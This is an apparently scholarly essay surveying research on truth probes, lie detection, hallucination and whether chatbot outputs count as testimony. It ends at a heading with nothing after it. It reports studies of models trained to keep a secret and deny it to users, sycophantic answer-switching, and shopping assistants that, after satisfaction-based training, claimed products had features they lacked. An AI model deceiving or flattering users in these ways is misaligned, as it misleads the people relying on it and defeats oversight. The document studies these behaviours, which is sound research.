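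Training a model to predict text could produce a state that separates true claims from false ones. A writer who has made several false claims is more likely to make another, so a model that distinguishes true claims from false ones can better predict the rest of the text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model quickly memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true statements from false ones, and its predictions improved. But a state that tracked what most writers accept, rather than what is true, would often improve predictions just as much.

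### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Economists can find out what someone believes by offering her a bet, such as a dollar if Gödel proved the theorem or a dollar if Peano did. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They count such a state as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

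1. Accuracy: the tags are mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: the tags fit together logically, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its tag.
3. Uniformity: one method of reading the tags works across different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on the tags, in the way one relies on beliefs, to determine what it outputs.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. But accuracy isn't enough to show that a state tracks truth, because researchers can only test it on settled questions, where other properties coincide with truth. A state that tracked whether a claim was easy to verify online would also pass. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't tag both "it is even" and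 "it is odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because the claims that most Westerners believe could also be coherent, as could the claims that are true in some imaginary world.

If a model tracked truth in the same way across subjects, researchers could read its beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition, uniformity, is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single state to look for.

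Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state that marks a claim as true or false by changing the state and checking whether the model's behavior changes. If a model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, it should recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push that state towards "false" and the model recommends a newspaper instead, they have evidence that it was using the state. The test is harder to apply in general because behavior depends on aims as well as beliefs, and someone who aims to deceive also benefits from knowing the truth.

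A model trained on histories of logic that swap Peano and Gödel might tag "Peano proved incompleteness" as true for the same reasons that existing models tag the correct sentence as true. The accuracy condition would count against calling this a belief, but it would be odd to deny that the model had one merely because its training texts were wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be *reasonable*, which would avoid this problem, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. Their condition is best understood as a way to find belief-like states in ordinary models, before using the same method to look for false beliefs.

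### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained some of the earliest truth probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well even on subjects left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for the model LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

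The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated versions. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. For statements about companies, negation reduced accuracy from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements plus the negated statements about one of these subjects, and tested them on the negated statements about the other. These probes classified only 53 to 63 per cent correctly.

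A probe that tracked truth would reverse its output when someone added "not" to a sentence. These probes often didn't, which suggests that they were tracking something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. They may have been tracking how closely the words in a sentence are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China".

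Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, obtained better results with short, unambiguous statements and the LLaMA-2 family of models. They averaged the activations for true statements, did the same for false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

This gives a direction, θ, in the space of activations. The simplest version of Marks and Tegmark's probe classifies a new statement by measuring how far its activations lie along θ. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models have a more general representation of truth.

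They also checked that these models weren't just representing how probable a sentence was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that answer makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about cities, probability and truth had a correlation of −0.63.

Marks and Tegmark also intervened on a model's activations. They gave the model some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". When they replaced certain activations at the end of the Chicago statement with those from the same prompt about Toronto, the model's prediction shifted towards "TRUE". This is good evidence that the model used those activations to label statements, but weaker evidence that it uses them to answer ordinary questions, when it hasn't been asked to judge a statement.

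### Negation, new subjects and harder claims

Later studies usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks false statements above true ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failures with negation came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in six subjects. The probes beat chance in no subjects for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low standard, but the trend supports their explanation. Probes trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes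 weren't creating the distinction themselves.

The same team used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, of which 55 per cent were correct. Of the answers the probe classed as true, 64 per cent were correct. For every 100 answers, the probe removed about 16 of the 45 wrong ones and 4 of the 55 right ones. The probe generalised from simple statements to real questions, but it classed most of the wrong answers as true.

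A probe's success also depends on which layer of the model it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By the fourth of the model's 32 layers, the probe was almost perfect on these sentences, but from the fourth to the tenth layer it scored close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, it did well on both kinds. The early layers seem to combine truth with whether the sentence contains "not", and the model separates the two later. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since each usually used a single layer.

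Probes did worse on harder claims, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the longer claims were true, but in a different direction. Sums with several steps gave similar results. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city also changed the direction, and in many layers the new direction was nearly at right angles to the original. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and they didn't compare the probes with what the models output.

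These results are evidence against a single truth direction that researchers could find from a few simple examples, but they don't rule out a more general one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one, including two on which the separate probes had failed. They conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions.

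Ying and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B used these directions to answer 1,024 factual questions. Changing its activations along specialised directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while changing them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7 per cent. The general direction therefore did worse on use than most of the specialised ones, although it best meets the uniformity condition. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a mixture of specialised directions that researchers can read but the model doesn't rely on.

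### Whether probes can tell a lie from a mistake

The separate probes failed on a dataset about sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and suggested a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, little better than guessing. Probes trained on four of the kinds transferred better in the version of the model without post-training, scoring 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 after post-training.

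This might mean that the model represents its flattering answers as false in a way the probes can't read. But the model may instead have come to represent the new answer as true, much as a student might change her mind after hearing from someone with a PhD. In that case, a truth probe should class the new answer as true. The experiment shows that the output changed, but not that the model still represented its first answer as correct.

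In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that a true statement would violate the user's expectations and count as a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank nearly every pair the wrong way round and score close to 0, while one that tracked honesty in this sense would score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

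Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this problem by establishing what a model believed before testing whether anyone could detect its lies. They trained versions of two Qwen models to have a secret and deny it. One version treated every user as female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it generated reasoning that mentioned the user was female, then used the feminine "contente". When the user asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

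Cooney and colleagues scored each lie detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it correctly identified, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When prompts told the original models to lie, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities typically scored between 81 and 85 per cent. On the models trained to keep a secret, their scores fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 82 per cent, partly because the researchers used only models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

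More capable models don't seem to remove the difficulty. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, but only when a prompt had asked for the lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that any such test is also circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first find out what it believes, so they can only test detectors on lies that are already detectable in some way.

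The models were trained to lie about their own behaviour and their assumptions about users, not about matters like the history of logic, so the result is only indirect evidence about an output that credits Peano. Still, it gives good reason not to conclude from a probe's reading alone that a chatbot "knew" its answer was false. Another reason is that a probe and an output can disagree because the model is uncertain. Poulis and colleagues mention earlier research which found that in such cases the probe is often just better calibrated, meaning its probabilities are closer to how often the answers are right.

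### Familiar names and missing facts

Some hallucinations seem to involve neither a false belief nor a lie. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. When the model acts as an assistant, features that lead it to decline are active by default. A familiar name in the question activates other features that suppress them.

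If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for a known name switch off the refusal and the model answers "basketball". If the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, the refusal stays on and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the known-name features during the Batkin question, the model answered that he played chess.

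The same thing can happen without any intervention when a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't retrieve any of his papers.

Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some were active for known films, cities, songs and athletes, and others for unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model decline questions about things it could normally describe, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about things that didn't exist. The researchers had found these features in the base model, before post-training, which suggests that post-training taught the model to use an existing distinction when declining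 questions.

These interventions are better evidence that a model uses an internal state than most truth-probe results are, because they changed whether the model answered at all. But the features track whether a name is familiar, not whether a claim is true. "Peano" is a familiar name, so it would suppress the refusal both in a question about the incompleteness theorem and in a question about what he ate on his wedding day. The model could then invent a false menu without internally marking it as true or false.

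Whether the model has misrepresented anything in such a case depends on the function of the known-name features. If their function is to track whether a name is familiar, they represented Karpathy correctly, and the error was treating familiarity as a reason to answer. If training selected them for tracking whether the model can answer the question, they misrepresented its ability to do so. The interventions support both descriptions equally.

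This mechanism explains only one kind of hallucination. It doesn't explain errors that a model learned from its training text. For example, a model trained on an article that credited Peano with Gödel's proof might retrieve that false claim as its answer.

### Whether beliefs need a truth marker

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that models represent the world. They consider five conditions from different theories of representation, which require internal states to carry information, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that models meet all five, citing experiments such as those on Othello-GPT and colour words. They also cite work in which researchers trained models on sequences produced by a hidden process. The models' activations came to encode how likely each state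 of that process was, given the sequence so far, which resembles having degrees of belief.

They are more cautious about beliefs and desires. On nearly every theory, these also require stable dispositions to act, and a chatbot's outputs may vary too much for goals to explain them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and conclude that the question is open. They also mention evidence of incoherence, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". Their explanation is that a model's representations may be real but very complex and dependent on context.

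Most of their evidence is about representations of things like board positions and colours, not about states that mark claims as true. That may not matter for whether models have beliefs. A small child can believe that there is milk in the fridge before she has any concept of truth, so she doesn't need to tag the belief "true". A model might likewise link the incompleteness theorem to Peano, and rely on that link in many contexts, without having a general truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth, but they look for one because it would be useful to find.

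The failures of truth probes are weak evidence that models lack beliefs, but stronger evidence that we can't yet tell whether a model believes an arbitrary claim. For a particular claim, it may be better to study the features that represent its content. Researchers could check which logician's features become active when the model processes a question about the theorem, then suppress them and see whether the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with features for Texas. If Gödel's features were active and strongly affected the answer in neutral contexts, but the model named Peano whenever a user preferred him, that would be better evidence that the model was saying something false to please the user than a reading from a general truth probe.

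Chalmers's more ambitious proposal, "propositional interpretability", is to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Gödel proved the theorem, wanting to answer the user's question, or thinking it 70 per cent likely that the user is a student. His main challenge for the field is "thought logging", which would record all of a system's important attitudes as they change over time. Existing methods do only part of this. Finding a feature for Peano identifies a concept in the model but not what the model takes to be true of him, and a truth probe classifies only the sentences researchers choose to test. Chalmers allows that a system's attitudes might differ from human beliefs and desires, so researchers can pursue the project without first settling whether models have minds.

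### Measuring a model's confidence

A thought log would need to include how confident the model is, and Keeling and Street doubt that current methods can measure this. They argue that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to a model generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have such states, although the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models do, current methods may not track them, in which case many published claims about models' confidence could be false.

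To measure a model's confidence, researchers commonly ask the model how confident it is, sample many answers and count how often they agree, or read the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Each method could measure something other than confidence. A model may answer "90 per cent" because people often write that. It may give the same answer a hundred times because post-training has made its outputs less varied. The probability of a token depends partly on how the model might word its answer. After "Incompleteness was proved by", a model might give "Gödel" 50 per cent, "Kurt" 40 and "Peano" 2. The 50 per cent would understate its confidence in Gödel, because "Kurt" would normally lead to the same answer.

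Researchers can correct for wording by adding up the probabilities of all the answers that mean the same thing. The total is a better measure of how likely the model is to name Gödel, but not necessarily of the probability the model internally assigns to the claim. For example, the two chatbots that credited Peano might both name him 95 per cent of the time, one because it represents the claim as true and the other because that answer pleases the user.

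## What counts as a factual error on each view

Both chatbots output the same false sentence, but only the first has an internal state that is wrong about who proved the theorem. So whether an output contains an error, and what kind, depends partly on one's theory of aboutness. The table compares four outputs: the sentence about Peano, a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, and a lucky guess, such as the right birthday for an obscure mathematician.

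| Output | Words inherit reference | Internal states have representational functions | Words need intentions, which models lack | Readers supply the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peano sentence | Falsehood | Misrepresentation, if a state for tracking who proved the theorem wrongly indicates Peano | No claim | Falsehood, as read |
| Invented citation | Failure to refer | Misrepresentation, if a state for tracking whether the paper exists is wrong | No claim | Failure to refer, as read |
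| "A bat is stuck in the window" | No definite claim | No misrepresentation, unless some state represents a particular scene | No claim | Depends on the reading chosen |
| Lucky guess | Truth | No misrepresentation, if no state represents the date | No claim | Truth, as read |

The column on internal states is about the model, while the others are about the printed words, so it is compatible with any of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept both of the last two columns because they think outputs have no literal meaning but readers give them an ersatz one. They can therefore still use the word "hallucination", by which they mean a sentence that is false on its most natural interpretation.

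No view counts a lucky guess as a factual error, though a reader cannot tell that it was a guess. Wyatt's *Output first* quotes OpenAI's explanation that standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than it would earn by declining to answer.

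### Citations to papers that don't exist

ChatGPT once cited a paper by Douglass North and Robert Thomas called "A Theory of Economic History" and described it as a classic, but no such paper exists. The NZ Herald reports the economist David Smerdon's guess about how the citation arose: highly cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, "history" is a likely next word, and North was a much-cited economic historian who had written a book with Thomas. Both names refer to real people, but the citation as a whole doesn't refer to any paper.

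Names and descriptions that stand for nothing are an old problem in philosophy. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, then "Zeus" contributes nothing, and it is hard to see how "Zeus does not exist" can be true. *Denotation Without Answerability* discusses "Matter of Bourguignon", a non-existent case that a lawyer cited in a brief. One might say that the citation failed to refer, or that it was never a candidate for referring because it had nothing to refer to.

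The philosopher Alexius Meinong held that things can have properties without existing, as Pegasus has wings. Bertrand Russell wanted to avoid non-existent objects. On his analysis, "The paper by North and Thomas called 'A Theory of Economic History' is a classic" makes three claims:

1. At least one paper fits the description.
2. At most one paper fits it.
3. Whatever fits it is a classic.

On Russell's view, the sentence about the paper is false because it claims that something fits the description, and nothing does. P. F. Strawson objected that if someone says "The present king of France is wise", the question of whether it is true doesn't arise, because there is no king to be wise or foolish. On his view, the sentence about the paper also fails to refer, so it is neither true nor false.

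Russell's analysis suits citations quite well, since a citation describes a paper by its author, title and date. But a citation can contain mistakes and still refer to a paper. If a chatbot dates Gödel's incompleteness paper to 1913 instead of 1931, it has still cited Gödel's paper. The example from economics may also refer to a real work, because the British economist John Hicks published a book called *A Theory of Economic History* in 1969. If the chatbot's title inherited its reference from that book, the output was a false statement about a real book rather than a reference to nothing. The names of North and Thomas count against this reading, but the theory of inherited reference includes no rule for how many details can be wrong before a citation stops referring.

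### Checking the claim and checking that the thing exists

A reader can check the sentence about Peano by looking up who proved the theorem. To check a citation, she has to find out whether the paper exists before she can ask whether it supports the claim. Searching for the title alone isn't enough, because in the economics example it would lead her to Hicks's book, and she might conclude that the citation was sound. She should check that the authors, title and date belong to the same work. If the citation gives a journal, volume and page numbers, she can also look at what the journal printed there.

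The corrections also differ. Denying the sentence about Peano is enough to correct it, but denying that North and Thomas's paper is a classic would still suggest that they wrote it.

A claim can also be true when the source cited for it does not exist. For example, a chatbot might output that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and cite an invented article as evidence. A reader who checks only the claim or only the citation may copy the invented article into her bibliography or reject the true claim.

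These checks don't depend on which theory of meaning is right. Someone who thinks the citation is meaningless would search the same library catalogue. The theories matter more to a developer who wants to know what went wrong inside the model. A familiar author's name can make a model less likely to decline a question, so the faulty state may be about what the model can answer rather than about any particular paper.

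### "Hallucination" and "bullshit"

People usually call both false statements and invented citations hallucinations. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that this word is misleading because it suggests that a model perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. It also suggests that something unusual happens when an output is false, although the model produces true outputs by the same process. They worried that the word encourages the wrong remedies and lets developers blame the model.

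They preferred "bullshit", in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but always tries to deceive people about what he is up to.

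Hicks, Humphries and Slater count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is *hard* bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and *soft* bullshit if he doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, it has no intention to convey truths.
3. If it does, it still doesn't intend to convey truths, because its design aims at convincing text rather than accurate text.
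4. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its outputs are true.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also suggests, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, because its design makes it seem like a person with beliefs to share. On this account, true outputs are bullshit too, because the model is just as indifferent to the truth when it produces them.

Having no intentions is a weak reason to call something indifferent. A thermometer doesn't intend to convey truths either, but its reading depends on the temperature, and nobody would call it indifferent in a worrying way. Fisher similarly objects that the wind isn't bullshitting when it makes a sound like "shhh", because it isn't a speaker and hasn't said anything. She proposes that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, which models can do but don't have to.

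Fisher illustrates this with a question about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT told a detailed story in which Major climbed out soaked and smiling. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suggests that the system had begun to check its outputs. But one answer from each month is little evidence of this, since random sampling could explain the difference.

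### Whether training for accuracy answers the charge

The third premise, that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing rather than accurate text, is hard to maintain if developers reward accurate answers in post-training. Wyatt reports a similar objection from Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth. The objection weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because judges can also reward a false answer that convinces them.

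*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) compares a model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but this helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true. The comparison also shows the limits of indirect tracking. Magnetic north is close enough to geographic north for most travellers, but not for one near the pole. Likewise, what people write is a good guide to who wrote Shakespeare's plays, but a poor guide on topics where many writers repeat the same mistake.

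Routledge also argues that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting. This is a good objection to applying Frankfurt's moral criticism to a model that has no motives, but it doesn't show that the model's outputs depend on the truth.

The experiments with truth probes and interventions are more direct evidence against complete indifference to the truth. But a model could carry information about what is true and still not use it when answering a customer, so researchers also have to compare its internal states with its outputs.

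Wyatt would judge the output instead of the process. On his account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. If someone asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth and none of them exist, the list is bullshit. If Claude's comments on a draft help its author improve it, the comments are not bullshit. This account avoids questions about a model's mind, but it differs greatly from Frankfurt's. A careful historian's well-supported answer would be bullshit if it turned out to be false and helped nobody, while a lucky guess that answered the question would not be.

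Hicks, Humphries and Slater's objection to "hallucination" has less force if the word simply means a plausible but false or invented output, because it then implies nothing about perception. The word can also be useful even if the same process produces true and false outputs, since people use the same memory to recall things correctly and incorrectly. A more practical problem is that the word covers both false claims and references to things that don't exist, which need different checks.

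### Comparing what a model states with its internal confidence

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. For each statement, they estimated the model's internal confidence, p, from the probability it gave to the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question. They also recorded what the model claimed in its ordinary response, y, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is:

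BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average confidence in the statements the model claimed were true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claimed were false. σ is the standard deviation of all the confidence values, q is the share of statements the model claimed were true, and r is a correlation between confidence and claims. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the model's confidence, and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on it.

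Suppose a model's confidence in four statements is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and last are true, its average confidence is 0.5 both in the statements it calls true and in those it calls false, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it claims that only the last two are true, r is about −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. A low index can therefore mean that a model is systematically lying, and one needs the sign of r to distinguish this from honesty.

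The index is meant to separate honest mistakes from indifference to the truth. A chatbot that credits Peano because it is confident that he proved the theorem is making an honest mistake, and such answers keep its index low. Its index would be high if it named Peano or Gödel regardless of its confidence.

Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants. Customers asked for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the customers couldn't see. The researchers compared the models before and after feedback training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

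| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information didn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the information didn't include the screen type for two of the three models on sale. Before the training, the assistant said so, but afterwards it suggested that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vivid colours.

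The training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding customers' immediate satisfaction can weaken the link between what a model represents and what it states. It doesn't show that rewarding accuracy has this effect, because the training didn't reward accuracy.

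The measure also treats the probability of a multiple-choice answer as the model's belief, although token probabilities can reflect things other than confidence. A high index might therefore show only that the model responds differently to two kinds of prompt.

Liang and colleagues also reported very high scores for two larger models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them a conflict of interest, made no significant difference, though Liang and colleagues note that the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show an effect. A more serious problem is that these tests used only scenarios with a known drawback, such as an investment fund with high risks. A perfectly honest model would disclose the drawback every time, so its claims would never vary and there would be no correlation to calculate. A nearly perfect model could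 get a high index from a few stray answers. The test would also need scenarios without a drawback to tell honesty from indifference.

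## When a reader may rely on a model's claim

When a reader asks a chatbot who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, she usually can't examine its activations or measure its internal confidence. She has only the answer and what she knows about how often such answers are right. The chatbot's reliability matters more to her than whether its words have meaning, and reliability is partly independent of meaning.

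### Reference without reliability, and reliability without meaning

A statement can refer to something and still be false. Luke's message, for example, is about Peano but is false. So even a conclusive argument that a chatbot's words refer would give readers no reason to believe the chatbot's claims.

People also rely on things that mean nothing. A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, though nobody put them there to inform her. If the numbers wore off a thermometer, the height of the mercury would still show whether today was warmer than yesterday. In both cases, a reliable connection to the thing one wants to know about is enough. This is why Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that people gain knowledge from outputs with only ersatz meaning.

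### Where aboutness still matters

Anyone measuring a model's reliability must first determine what its claims are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The paper's definition of an error depends only on the question and the response, so it can't cover this case. Someone has to decide which phones the answer is about before scoring it.

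To call the sentence crediting Peano in Luke's article an error, one has to compare it with what Peano did, which makes sense only if the sentence is about him. A definition of error that doesn't mention meaning can miss this kind of error. For example, *Innovation* (2026) explains a mathematical framework, due to Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a statement counts as a fact if it occurs in the kind of documents the model learned from. If those documents are Wikipedia articles, the model hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The sentence crediting Peano would therefore count as a fact if Wikipedia contained Luke's article.

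Knowing what a model's internal states are about also helps to predict where it will fail on new questions. A mercury thermometer might be right every day for ten years in London and then fail in a Siberian winter, because mercury freezes at about −39°C. Someone could predict this failure from how the thermometer works, but not from its record. Similarly, suppose two chatbots have each named the right mathematician for 940 out of 1,000 theorems. If one has internal states that track who proved each theorem, and the other has states that track whose name people attach to it, they will differ on results such as l'Hôpital's rule, which Johann Bernoulli discovered.

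Knowing what a model represents can also show how to correct an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult partly because models receive tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letters. A wrong birthday and a wrong letter count are equal errors in a model's record, but reasoning step by step won't reveal a birthday the model never learned.

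### A speaker's word and an instrument's record

*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) uses two cases to explain a common distinction between testimony and instruments. In the first, Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and by saying yes, she gives him her assurance that it is. In the second, Sam takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer shows 38.2°C. The thermometer's makers may vouch for its general reliability, but nobody has vouched for this particular reading.

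On assurance views of testimony, part of Sam's reason to believe Penny is that she gave her word. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that someone who relies on a thermometer has only her own grounds for doing so, such as its track record or her trust in the manufacturer.

Another view is that testimony gives people knowledge because the speaker's statements are reliable, whatever she believes. Jennifer Lackey supports this with the example of a creationist who teaches evolution. The teacher doesn't believe the theory, but she teaches it well because that is her job, so her pupils can still learn about evolution from her.

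The example shows that a source can be worth relying on without believing what it states, which removes one objection to relying on chatbots. But the teacher's statements are reliable because biologists worked out the theory, and she knows it and sticks to it. Readers need a comparable reason to expect a chatbot's statements to be accurate, and its fluency doesn't provide one.

Lackey herself holds that only persons can testify, because only they have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman and Miller report that the philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why testimony should require these if it doesn't require belief. An eavesdropper can learn from a speaker who did not intend to inform her.

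Messengers are also a problem for the assurance view. In another of Freiman and Miller's examples, a policeman on patrol asks after his wife through a paperboy and two neighbours, and the reply "She's fine" comes back the same way. The paperboy vouches only for having passed the message on accurately, not for the wife's health. A chatbot that copies a sentence from a web page has much the same role. The comparison is weaker when the chatbot composes a sentence that nobody wrote, because there may be no original source whose message it is passing on.

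### Whether chatbots testify

Freiman and Miller propose an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony". A machine's linguistic output belongs to it, in a given context, if and only if:

1. People designed the machine to produce the output in a way that, to its audience, sufficiently resembles testimony.
2. The output conforms to a norm that is based on, or similar to, the norm for human testimony in the same context.

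Passengers hear an automated airport announcement as they would an employee's, and they expect it to be just as accurate. Freiman and Miller think it would be odd to call the employee's announcement an assertion but not the computer's, since both have the same function and passengers learn the same thing from them.

Chatbots easily meet the first condition, but it is less clear that they meet the second. A person who states a fact is normally supposed to have good grounds for it, and a chatbot may often break this norm if its developers reward convincing answers. Freiman and Miller also wrote in 2020 that machines' assertions were scripted in advance and restricted to particular contexts. Neither is true of today's chatbots, so nobody can check every sentence they might produce, whereas an airline can check every announcement its system might make.

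The resemblance to testimony can therefore mislead readers. When a person gives a detailed answer with dates and sources, the detail is some evidence that she has looked into the matter. A chatbot can produce the same detail without having done so. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources of information and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

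Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines testify, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it outputs. They conclude that an output can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for it. This condition may be right for testimony, but it is too strong for evidence. Nobody accepts responsibility for tree rings, yet they justify a forester's belief about a tree's age because she knows how rings form. A reader who knows that a chatbot correctly answers about 97 per cent of questions like hers also has evidence, even if nobody accepts responsibility for the answer.

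The two grounds for belief are connected, since a speaker's reputation is a kind of track record. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* says people should stake some reputation on what they publicly assert, so that others can track how reliable they are. Readers can keep a similar record for a chatbot, but its developers may replace the underlying model while keeping the name, so a record from last year may be about a different model.

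A chatbot's output therefore sounds like testimony, but a reader who has only the output should treat it like a reading from an instrument. She needs evidence about how often such outputs are right, and on what kinds of questions.

### Whether a good record is enough for knowledge

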